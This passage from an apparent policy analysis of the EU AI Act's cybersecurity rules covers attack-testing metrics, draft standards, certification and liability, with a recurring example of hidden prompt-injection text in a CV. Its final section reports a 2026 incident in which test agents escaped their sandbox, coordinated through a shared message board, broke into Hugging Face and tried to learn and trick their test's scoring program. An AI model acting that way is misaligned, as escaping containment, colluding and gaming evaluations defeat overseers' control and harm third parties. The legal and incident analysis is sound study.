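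They also note that proofs of this kind rest on restrictive assumptions. The software that produces the proofs can be wrong too. Talluri cites a study by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established verification tools. A provider should therefore name the tool, its version and the exact range. Within those limits, certification is the strongest evidence available, but it suits narrow systems with simple inputs much better than chatbots.

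### Measures that reward weak testing

A regulator that wants to compare providers needs a common measure. The table lists four candidates and the easiest way to score well on each without building a better system.

| Measure | What it shows | How weak testing improves the score | What the regulator should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | How often the attempted attacks work | Old or clumsy attacks lower the rate | Attacks chosen by someone else, with results for the worst technique |
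| Cost or time to defeat | How much effort an attacker needs | Unskilled testers take longer or give up | Several independent teams with a stated minimum of skill and access |
| Coverage of listed attack types | Which types the provider considered | One easy attempt per type fills the list | A minimum effort for each type, and a regular update of the list |
| Quality of the process | Whether the provider tests, records and repairs | Good records can hide poor results | Test results, and repeat tests of a sample of repairs |

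Attack success rate rewards weak testing most directly. If the law set a limit of 1%, a provider that ran 10,000 old attacks and reported a 0.1% success rate would pass, while a competitor whose specialists succeeded in 12% of their attempts would fail, even if it then fixed the flaws they found. A success rate is a fair measure only if the same outsiders attack both systems with the same effort.

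A provider that chooses its own testers also benefits from weak testing when the measure is time to defeat, because poor testers make a system look strong. But this weakness is easier to correct, because an official can judge testers' qualifications more readily than the quality of 10,000 attack inputs. A provider could also lengthen the time by limiting how many requests each account may send, which is a legitimate improvement because the limit slows real attackers too.

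Process measures are the easiest to audit. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act into checks that an assessor can carry out. Only one of their seven checks for Article 15 concerns attacks. For that check, the assessor determines whether the provider conducts adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities. They don't intend the list to be exhaustive, but an assessor who relied on that check alone would have to answer "yes" whether the provider's testers broke the system in ten minutes or needed a week.

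The best combination is probably a fixed set of attacks as a minimum, which the regulator chooses and often revises, followed by a timed attempt by independent experts to break the system. Each test should also include a measure of the system's usefulness, like China's limit on refusing legitimate questions.

### Proposals for judging the evidence

Tamponi and colleagues argue that nobody can test whether a system is robust in general. The provider must first specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes the system has to withstand. Both depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model.

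Researchers tested a neural network that finds kidney cancer in tissue images against six attacks at three strengths each. Other researchers trained a network to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in China, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both groups measured how well their network separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the attack or the change in X-ray source. Only the first study provides evidence about resistance to attack, because the second tested for accidental failures.

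Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for principles and terms, and specific standards for fields such as medicine. The specific standards would list the changes a system may face, with their causes and remedies. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, where providers could propose new methods and share their experience. For resistance to attack, the repository is the most useful part of the proposal, because its maintainers could add a test for a new attack long before they could revise a standard.

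The proposal has gaps in its treatment of attacks. Tamponi and colleagues' summary of Article 15 covers the duties on errors and feedback loops but omits paragraph 5, which covers attacks. They also cite the accident paragraph as 15(3), although it is 15(4) in the final Act. As a result, they treat attacks as one more kind of change to a system's input, alongside noise and bad weather. A list of such changes does not specify the attacker's skill, time or access.

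The medical example also carries a risk, because it describes what two groups of researchers chose to test, which may not include every test that each system needs. Somebody could tamper with chest X-rays as well as tissue images. If providers may decide which changes are relevant, some will leave out attacks. A public repository could have a similar effect, since providers would benefit from proposing tests that their own systems pass. The standards bodies would need independent experts to assess each proposal.

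In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) distinguish a test, which produces observations, from an audit, which judges whether the evidence supports a specific claim. They reviewed 74 studies, derived 43 requirements for robustness audits and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The researchers added a 44th requirement, on components from other companies, in response to the practitioners' comments.

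Several of the requirements would improve a compliance file on attacks:

- The audit states whether it covers attacks, accidents or both, and which conditions it excludes.
- The auditor discloses what access they had. They may have seen only the system's answers, or also the model's internal workings, or also the developer's code, data and internal test results.
- The auditor discloses who selected and paid them.
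- The provider's evidence gets a new assessment after important changes, including the discovery of new attack methods.
- The audit identifies components from outside suppliers, and explains how limited access to them restricts the conclusion.

For the CV-screening tool, the claim might be that an applicant with a trial account and 50 attempts has less than a 1% chance of moving a weak CV into the top 20. This is far better than a general statement that the tool is "robust". An auditor would ask who made those attempts, against which version and with what result. If another company supplies the language model and refuses access to it, the auditor would have to state that the conclusion is based only on the tool's answers.

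The survey supports the requirements less strongly than the 81% figure suggests. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. Respondents could also easily agree that an audit should check the quality of its data. Nobody has yet used the full set of requirements in a real audit, so it is unknown whether two auditors would reach the same conclusion about the same system. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge this. Their project received funding from Deloitte, which sells audits, although they report that the firm had no role in the study.

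They excluded studies that dealt only with cybersecurity and had no direct connection to robustness, and they did not systematically map their requirements to the AI Act. They advise standards bodies against prescribing a single test, metric or threshold, which is sensible given how much systems differ. But this leaves the hardest question open, because an auditor could follow all 44 requirements and still not know whether to test a hiring tool with 50 attack attempts or 5,000. Someone has to specify the minimum attacker capability a system must withstand, as the Code of Practice does for the theft of model weights.

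Officials also need to be able to follow the reasoning in the compliance file. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) suggest using an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a main claim into smaller ones and links each to its evidence and to known objections. When a new attack appears, the provider can see which claims it undermines and which evidence needs replacing. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues expect some attacks to succeed, and judge an assurance case by how well the system deals with them.

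Their definition of an attack includes any input that may produce unintended output, even if the user meant well. This is practical for detecting failures but a poor basis for statistics, because the combined failure rate can be low even when a few attacks always work. The assurance case should therefore make separate claims about honest and manipulated CVs, each with its own tests.

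## 2026: standards, certificates and the presumption of compliance

A provider that defends its CV-screening tool with its own test results has to persuade an authority that the tests were good enough. The AI Act offers ways to avoid much of this argument. An authority must assume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if one of the following is true:

- The provider has followed a harmonised standard that covers those requirements (Article 40).
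- The system has a certificate from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act (Article 42(2)).
- The system satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of connected products and software (Article 42(3), which the 2026 amendments added).

The presumption of compliance covers only what the standard, certificate or manufacturer's declaration covers. None of these routes was ready for use in the autumn of 2026.

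### The draft standard on attacks

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standards for the AI Act in a joint committee. Their draft European standard on attacks, prEN 18282, is intended to support Article 15(5), according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

The draft follows the article's list of attacks. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Before choosing measures, the provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies its AI-specific vulnerabilities and the threats to it, and decides which risks matter. Afterwards, the provider tests the measures and documents every step.

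Some of the draft's definitions are clearer than the Act's wording. The draft names prompt injection, which Article 15 does not, and defines an indirect form in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the system later processes. This definition fits the applicant who adds white text to her CV. The draft also counts attempts to compromise a system's "security properties" as attacks, so it clearly covers someone who extracts training data without altering anything. Its scope includes organisational solutions, although its annex of recommended organisational controls is not binding.

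The Act's notion of risk concerns harm to people. The draft repeats it but adds "cybersecurity risk", the potential for loss or disruption, which a note links to harm to an organisation. If a hidden instruction lifts a mediocre accountant to the top of a list of applicants, the employer loses little, but the applicant who drops out of the top 20 loses a chance of a job. A provider that used only the draft's cybersecurity definition would therefore rate the attack as minor.

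The draft also mixes accidents with attacks, as the Cybersecurity Act does. It defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", but defines a cybersecurity incident as any event that compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, which would include a power cut. The clauses on measures cover only attacks and model flaws, so the confusion should cause the most problems in the risk assessment.

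prEN 18282 does not cover conventional cybersecurity. Article 15(5) still applies if a thief uses a stolen administrator password to change the CV tool's scoring instructions, so following the standard would give a presumption of compliance with only part of that paragraph.

The draft probably prescribes a process and leaves the level of protection to the provider. Its introduction promises an "appropriate" level of protection but does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify it in the documentation. The scope promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution is adequate, but the clause on acceptance criteria shares a single page with four other headings, which leaves little room for pass thresholds that suit both hiring tools and medical scanners. One testing clause covers what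 an attacker is assumed to know, but no heading covers an attacker's money, time or number of attempts. The Code of Practice specifies these, at least in part, for attackers trying to steal model weights.

AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, may need more than the draft offers. If the CV tool could also send rejection e-mails, a hidden instruction could make it reject the other 399 applicants. The best protection is to restrict the tool's permissions in ordinary software outside the model, so that no e-mail leaves without a recruiter's approval, whatever the model has read. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that any standard for such systems must deal with permissions at this level. They report that recent surveys of attacks on agents came too late for the working drafts of January 2026. The May version devotes less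 than two of its 55 pages to threats specific to generative models. Nannini and colleagues link the standard to Article 15(4), which covers accidents, but the draft itself names Article 15(5).

The draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. At this stage, national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft. The German comment period ended on 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. The presumption of compliance begins only after CEN and CENELEC publish a final version and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The iTeh catalogue lists the draft as not harmonised.

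### The standard on accidents falls behind

The corresponding draft standard for accidents was prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, describes a framework of terms, "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular fields. On that description, the standard would give the maker of a cancer-detection system a way to choose measures of accuracy but would not set a minimum score. The draft had not reached enquiry by 5 May 2026.

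The committee then seems to have divided the work differently. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now describes prEN 18229-2 as covering transparency and lists accuracy as a new Part 4. Part 4 started on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The descriptions of Parts 2 and 4 don't mention robustness, which presumably belongs in a further part. The split matches the Commission's request for standards, which lists accuracy and robustness separately, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*.

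The standard for attacks is therefore further along than the one for accidents. The provider of a CV tool may get a presumption of compliance for instructions that an applicant hides on purpose before it gets one for instructions that an applicant pastes in by mistake, even if the two files are identical.

### Why the standards were late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, while the legislators were still negotiating the Act, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The final text appeared in July 2024, so the drafters had less than ten months to work from it. European standards often take two or three years, because national delegations have to agree on them. It is also hard to standardise defences that researchers have not yet made reliable. CEN-CENELEC acknowledge in prEN 18282 that security techniques for AI are still evolving and "cannot be equally mature or available" for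 every kind of system.

Nannini and colleagues report that CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote, with a target of late 2026. Drafts normally go through a second vote. Skipping it saves months, but national bodies lose their chance to reject the final wording.

Late standards raise costs because each provider must work out for itself what "appropriate" means and then defend its answer. Some must also pay a notified body they could otherwise have avoided. The European Parliament and the Council relied on a similar argument when they postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards, with those two dates as the latest possible. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so Article 15 will apply to hiring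 tools from December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished. In that case, the Commission could adopt its own technical rules under Article 41, called common specifications, which give the same presumption of compliance.

The delay also affects machinery, which the 2026 regulation moved out of the AI Act's direct application. The European Parliament and Council allowed manufacturers to rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own AI standards. If prEN 18282 is unfinished, machinery manufacturers would also have no standard on attacks.

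### Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act

No AI-specific certification scheme appears to exist yet. EUCC, the first scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, covers hardware and software products in general. Laboratories evaluate these products using the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, and its companion methodology, according to the text on EUR-Lex (2025).

A company that sells an AI system as software could apply for an EUCC certificate, but the certificate might provide little evidence of protection against the attacks in Article 15(5). The company writes a document, called the security target, that lists the security functions the laboratory will evaluate. It could list only login and encryption, and the certificate would then give no presumption of compliance for attacks on the model.

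The Common Criteria have a scale for attackers, which Article 15 lacks. Evaluators score a successful attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it takes. An attack that needs one expert for less than a day, with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access, scores 6 points. If any successful attack on a product scores below 10, the product does not count as resistant even to attackers with "basic" potential. On this scale, the safeguards that experts at Britain's AI Security Institute defeated in about seven hours would fail at the lowest level. The comparison is rough, because the scale comes from evaluating products such as smart cards and firewalls, and an attack on a language model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

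The EU may be able to add AI-specific tests without a new scheme. EUCC allows for "state-of-the-art documents", which specify evaluation methods or set security requirements for a category of products. Such a document could explain how a laboratory should attack an image classifier and score the results. It would help only the few providers who seek a certificate, but it would give them a level to meet.

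### The Cyber Resilience Act

Article 42(3) applies to high-risk systems that fall within the Cyber Resilience Act and meet the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. Such systems "shall be deemed to comply" with the article's cybersecurity requirements. The conditions are:

- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, such as protection against unauthorised access and the absence of known exploitable vulnerabilities.
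- The manufacturer has the required processes for finding and repairing vulnerabilities.
- The manufacturer demonstrates, in its EU declaration of conformity, that the product reaches the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The declaration is the signed document by which it takes responsibility for compliance.

The last condition matters most for AI, because the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements do not mention poisoned training data or adversarial examples. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI #18* overlooks this condition, describing the rule as if meeting the security-by-design requirements were enough. It also lists backups and fail-safe plans among the defences against attackers, although Article 15 mentions them only for accidents. A provider that relied on this summary could issue a declaration that covers passwords and backups but not attacks on the model.

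Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, however, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider attempts by outsiders to alter the system, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. An authority could therefore reject a declaration that did not cover them. The manufacturer must meet the conditions before it is "deemed" to comply, and an authority can dispute that it has, even though "deemed" sounds more final than "presumed".

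Article 42(3) does not change the rule. The European Parliament and Council explain in Recital 19 that they wanted to make it more visible and leave the relationship between the two laws as it was. The paragraph became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*, but it has no practical effect yet. Article 15 starts to apply on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027. Hiring tools will therefore have to meet Article 15 for nine days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, which is meant to help them comply, become binding.

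The rule covers only the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, namely paragraph 5 and the cybersecurity part of paragraph 1. The provider must still show that the system is accurate, declare its accuracy, and make it "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults under paragraph 4. A declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act may therefore cover an instruction hidden in a CV, but it does not cover text from a chatbot request that an applicant pastes in by accident.

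Many high-risk systems cannot use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, cars and aircraft, which have their own rules, so it does not help the cancer-detection system. It also may not cover a CV tool that employers use only through a web browser, because it applies to products and the remote services that belong to them, and a purely online service may be neither. It more clearly covers software that the employer installs. For that software, the two routes fit together reasonably well, with the Cyber Resilience Act covering passwords and updates and prEN 18282 covering attacks on the model.

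### The ETSI standard and the British code

ETSI, a third European standards organisation, has already finished a standard on attacks against AI, EN 304 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. Slovenia published it as a national standard on 6 January 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). The standard applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk, but not to academics who build systems only for research.

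The standard grew out of the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary document that the British government published in January 2025. Its thirteen principles range from staff awareness and threat assessment to supply chains, testing, monitoring and the disposal of old data and models. The code distinguishes what companies "shall" do from what they "should" do. For example, developers "shall" test a system before release but only "should" use independent testers. Like prEN 18282, the code describes good practice without specifying how strong an attacker the system must withstand.

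Neither EN 304 223 nor the British code gives a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because a standard does so only if the Commission cites it for that purpose. EN 304 223 is not among the drafts that Nannini and colleagues list under the Commission's request for AI Act standards. The British code cannot qualify because it is a government publication, not a European standard.

Standards that are not harmonised can still be useful. Under Annex IV of the AI Act, a provider without a harmonised standard must describe its own solutions and list the other standards it applied. An authority would probably take a well-documented application of EN 304 223 as evidence of care, but it would still have to judge whether the result was appropriate. It could not treat the standard as sufficient for adversarial examples merely because the standard is European.

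### Who checks before the sale

Most providers of high-risk systems check themselves. The table shows the main cases.

| System | Who assesses it | What happens without harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III | The provider alone | The provider still assesses itself, but must justify its own solutions |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | A notified body must assess the system |
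| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law prescribes | Where that law lets manufacturers who follow standards assess themselves, this option is closed |

Common specifications can take the place of missing standards. When a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside check, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and must delegate it to notified bodies, at the provider's expense.

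Under the 2026 regulation, a product manufacturer may assess itself only if it has applied standards or common specifications "covering all requirements" in Articles 8 to 15. A toy maker that fully followed prEN 18282 would not meet this condition, because the draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity. It would also need standards on accuracy, robustness and the other requirements. Until those exist, it has to use a notified body for a toy with a high-risk AI component.

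Notified bodies may also be unprepared to assess resistance to attacks. Bodies that already assess medical devices or lifts may assess AI in those products if their competence has been checked, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the regulation's entry into force, by late January 2028. The regulation also created a list of codes that define what each body is competent to assess. The codes distinguish systems by product, biometric function and technology, with separate entries for text, images, generative AI and agents, but none concerns security testing. A body could therefore hold the right code for medical image analysis without having tried to fool an image classifier, although the Act does require its staff to know the requirements they assess.

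The Cyber Resilience Act applies its own assessment procedures to the security requirements for products it classes as important or critical, even if the AI Act would let the provider check its own compliance. Some of those procedures involve an outside body.

Every provider must prepare technical documentation before the sale, keep it up to date, and hold it for ten years. Annex IV requires it to describe, among other things:

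- the cybersecurity measures in place;
- the testing procedures, the data and the metrics, with test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- the risk management system;
- the harmonised standards that the provider applied, or else its own solutions in detail.

The entry on cybersecurity is a single line, and a provider could fill it with a list of products it has bought. The signed test reports are more informative, because an official can see whether the testers tried prompt injection and what happened. The draft of prEN 18282 would expand this part of the file, with separate entries on circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for Annex IV, and notified bodies must accept it. This is reasonable for a small company, but the Commission should keep the test results in the form,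 because being small does not protect a provider from attack.

A change in outside circumstances does not trigger a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to the system itself that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If attackers find a way to defeat the CV tool's filter, the tool itself has not changed, so the original assessment stands. The provider must still monitor the system and review its risks. But if it responds to the attack by replacing the language model, it may have to repeat the whole assessment, which gives it a reason to prefer a smaller repair.

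### Following a standard and resisting an attack

The main objection to all of these routes is that they give a provider credit for following steps, even if attackers can still make the system fail. Suppose the CV tool's provider follows the final version of prEN 18282 in full. It identifies prompt injection as a threat, installs a filter, tests 20 known techniques and documents everything. An expert then gets a hidden instruction through in ten minutes. No outsider checked the tool before the sale, but the provider still benefits from the presumption of compliance, and the authority has to rebut it. If the standard does not specify the minimum level of attacker the tool must resist, the provider can reply that it met every criterion.

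This concern has some support among people close to the drafting. Nannini and colleagues, a group of nine that includes two people listed in StandICT.eu's entries for the standards on trustworthy AI, find that the standards only partly address the problems of agents. They cite The Future Society, a research organisation, for the view that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A complete file for such a system would prove very little.

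Cost also limits access to standards. DIN charges at least EUR 149.80 for the draft standard prEN 18282, so an applicant who believes a CV tool treated her unfairly would have to pay to read the standard's criteria. The EU's Court of Justice held in March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest can require their disclosure. That decision concerned standards for toys and has not made standards free in general.

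Defenders of the system can reply that the presumption is open to challenge. An authority can test the tool itself, and if its attacks succeed easily, that is good evidence that the provider misapplied the standard or that the standard is inadequate. Article 82 also lets an authority demand corrective action against a system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system complies with the Act. National governments can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then withdraw or restrict the standard's citation.

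They can also point out that providers would still have paperwork to do if the presumption were abolished. Without a standard, the provider of a hiring tool would still assess itself, but it would write its file using its own method. Officials in 27 countries would then have to compare files that had little in common. A common list of threats and tests at least makes omissions visible. The draft also includes red-team exercises, so a provider that applies it properly will have done more than write documents.

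These replies are convincing about standards in general, but they depend on authorities testing systems as well as reading files. They also do not address the fact that prEN 18282 sets no minimum for the attacker's skill, time and access. Before citing the standard, the Commission could insist on such a minimum for each kind of high-risk use, or it could restrict the citation until CEN and CENELEC add one. It would also have to press for frequent revision, since standards bodies normally review a standard only every five years.

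## 2023 to 2026: how compliance is judged after an attack

A presumption of compliance helps the provider of a CV-screening tool until an authority has reason to examine the tool itself, and a successful attack is an obvious reason. No court has yet fined or cleared a provider under Article 15, because it does not apply until December 2027. The nearest precedent is a GDPR case about a hacked tax office.

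### The Bulgarian tax agency

In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that someone had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computer system and published personal data from it. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman sought 1,000 leva (about EUR 510) because she feared that criminals would misuse her data or blackmail her. The agency produced documents about its precautions and argued that it could not be liable for a malicious attack by outsiders. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the GDPR, which requires security measures "appropriate" to the risk.

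The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), sided fully with neither party. It held that:

- A breach by outsiders is not enough, by itself, to show that the measures were inappropriate. The GDPR aims to reduce the risk of breaches and does not claim to eliminate it. It also lets the controller (here the agency) show that its measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if the controller had to prevent every breach.
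- The controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. If victims had to prove the opposite, their right to compensation would lose much of its effect.
- The attacker's involvement does not excuse the controller. To avoid paying, the controller must prove that it is "in no way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

A controller can meet the last test by showing that its own failings did not cause the damage. Suppose the agency had not updated one server for a year, but the hackers got in by bribing an employee and never touched that server. The missing updates would be a failing, but not the cause of the damage.

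The Court also explained how judges should assess the measures. They first identify the risks and how likely and severe they are, then ask whether the measures were appropriate to them. They must look at what the measures were, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice, so an encryption policy that nobody followed would count for little. An expert's report may help, but judges must not treat it as automatically sufficient.

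### How far the ruling carries over to Article 15

The first holding probably carries over to the AI Act, although Article 15(5) is worded more like a duty of result than the GDPR is. The Court's argument about proof also applies, because the Act requires providers to document their compliance, and the documents would be worthless if one successful attack were enough to prove non-compliance.

The holding on how to judge measures also carries over, which limits how far a provider can rely on paperwork. If an applicant gets a hidden instruction past the CV tool, an authority should check whether the filter was switched on and what it stopped, as well as whether the risk assessment covered prompt injection. A provider that followed a harmonised standard would still start from a better position than the tax agency, because the AI Act makes the authority presume compliance, whereas under the GDPR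 a certificate or code of conduct is only one "element" in showing it.

The GDPR's burden of proof carries over to the AI Act only in part. The Court based it on the GDPR's accountability principle, which has no general equivalent in the AI Act. Article 16 of the AI Act requires a provider to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, but an authority that wants to impose a fine would normally have to prove the breach. The applicant who lost her place in the top 20 is in a weaker position than the authority, because the AI Act gives her no right to compensation. She would have to rely on other law and, in many claims, prove the provider's failing herself.

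The holding on attackers adds little to Article 15(5), because that paragraph is meant to make systems withstand attacks by outsiders. A provider can hardly excuse a weak system by pointing out that an outsider attacked it.

The ruling already applies directly to the employer, which is the controller of the applicants' data. If hackers steal all 400 CVs, the employer must prove that its security, probably including its choice of tool, was appropriate.

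### Compensation for defective products

The new product liability rules give some victims a claim that the AI Act doesn't. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people for damage from a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 (9 December before a correction in May 2026). Software counts as a product, and Recital 13 treats the developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

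Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The job applicant therefore cannot claim for a lost chance of employment. A patient can claim if an outsider tampers with her scans and the cancer-detection system then misses her tumour.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements" into account when judging defectiveness. They must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage suffered, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. A breach of Article 15(5) should count as such a breach once the article applies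 to medical devices in August 2028. Until then, the patient would rely on the cybersecurity duties in the medical devices regulation.

The victim may not know how the attack worked, but if her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Test reports prepared for an authority can therefore reach the victim's lawyer, and a report showing that testers broke the system and nobody fixed it would be very useful to her. This could tempt some manufacturers to test less, but a manufacturer with no test results would struggle to rebut a presumption of defect.

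The attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Suppose the patient's damage is EUR 200,000 and the system lacked a check for altered images that she was entitled to expect. The manufacturer owes her the full EUR 200,000 and can try to recover money from the attacker, if the attacker is found. But this rule applies only if the product was defective. If a very sophisticated attacker defeated a system that was as safe as people were entitled to expect, the patient has no claim under the directive, so here too a successful attack does not by itself prove the case against the manufacturer.

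The manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. This defence could cover a new kind of attack, but it protects the manufacturer less than Article 8 of the AI Act, which refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. One published paper might make a weakness discoverable long before most competitors had acknowledged it. The manufacturer cannot argue that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was a missing security update that it could have supplied. A CV tool or scanner that is exempt from Article 15 because its design predates the deadline is not exempt from these liability rules on that ground.

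### What the Commission can do

The maximum fine for breaching the duties on high-risk systems is EUR 15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. National authorities will impose most of these fines, and many were not ready in 2026. By March, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

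The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), conduct its own evaluation of a model (Article 92), and order the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101; Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

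The Commission can fine a provider only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. The theft of a model's weights does not by itself prove either, so the Commission would have to show what a careful provider would have done differently. Article 101 also allows fines for withholding information or giving misleading answers, which is much easier to prove.

A provider that signs the Code of Practice does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, but the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Those commitments can also be used against the provider. An official can check whether the company tested its defences against the attackers named in its Security Goal, and failing to do what it promised would be good evidence of negligence.

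The AI Office first used its powers within weeks, when it sent formal information requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and asked about copyright and training data. A request does not mean that the Commission suspects a breach, but the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

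### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the first major incident to test these rules, OpenAI's own models, rather than an outside attacker, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026. It had been testing how well the models could attack software. The test environment was meant to be isolated, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test.

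OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many separate copies of its models, running as agents that should have worked alone, came to work together by using a shared software service as a message board. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there during the incident came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up on these tasks.

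METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack. The most common reason in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the program did not include the check the agents were trying to get round.

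The flaw was previously unknown, which counts in OpenAI's favour because no provider can repair a flaw that nobody has found, but the company's conduct in the weeks before the attack counts against it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use the message board and saw agents gain forbidden access to the internet. On 5 July, after the shared service had broken down, the company opened a security incident, closed one known route and rebuilt the service. The managers who led that response did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them.

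If a court assessed OpenAI's measures as the Court of Justice assesses a controller's, the events of May would probably matter more than the attack itself, because they made another escape foreseeable. OpenAI could reply that it had rebuilt the service, but it had done so without understanding the main problem. Outsiders would find it hard to assess the measures further, because the agreement between OpenAI and the investigators excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned repairs. On those points, the public has mainly OpenAI's own account.

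Hugging Face would face a similar question if the intruders had reached personal data. The intrusion does not prove that its security was inappropriate, particularly since the agents used unknown flaws there as well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. The main intrusion began on a Saturday, so weekend alerts may have been slower before. The improvement is weak evidence that the earlier arrangement was inappropriate, but a judge would probably ask about it.

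### Attack, insider threat, loss of control or accident

The legal texts classify the July events differently, depending on whose duty is at stake.

| Text | Whose duty | Classification | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Hugging Face | Breach of security, if personal data were affected | Hugging Face must prove that its measures were appropriate |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Provider of a high-risk system that the agents tamper with | Probably an outside attack | None until December 2027 |
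| AI Act, Article 55 | OpenAI | Possible failure to reduce systemic risks or to secure its infrastructure | Disputed, because the models were under test |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 6 | OpenAI | Insider threat | Covers the break-in at OpenAI, not the harm to Hugging Face |
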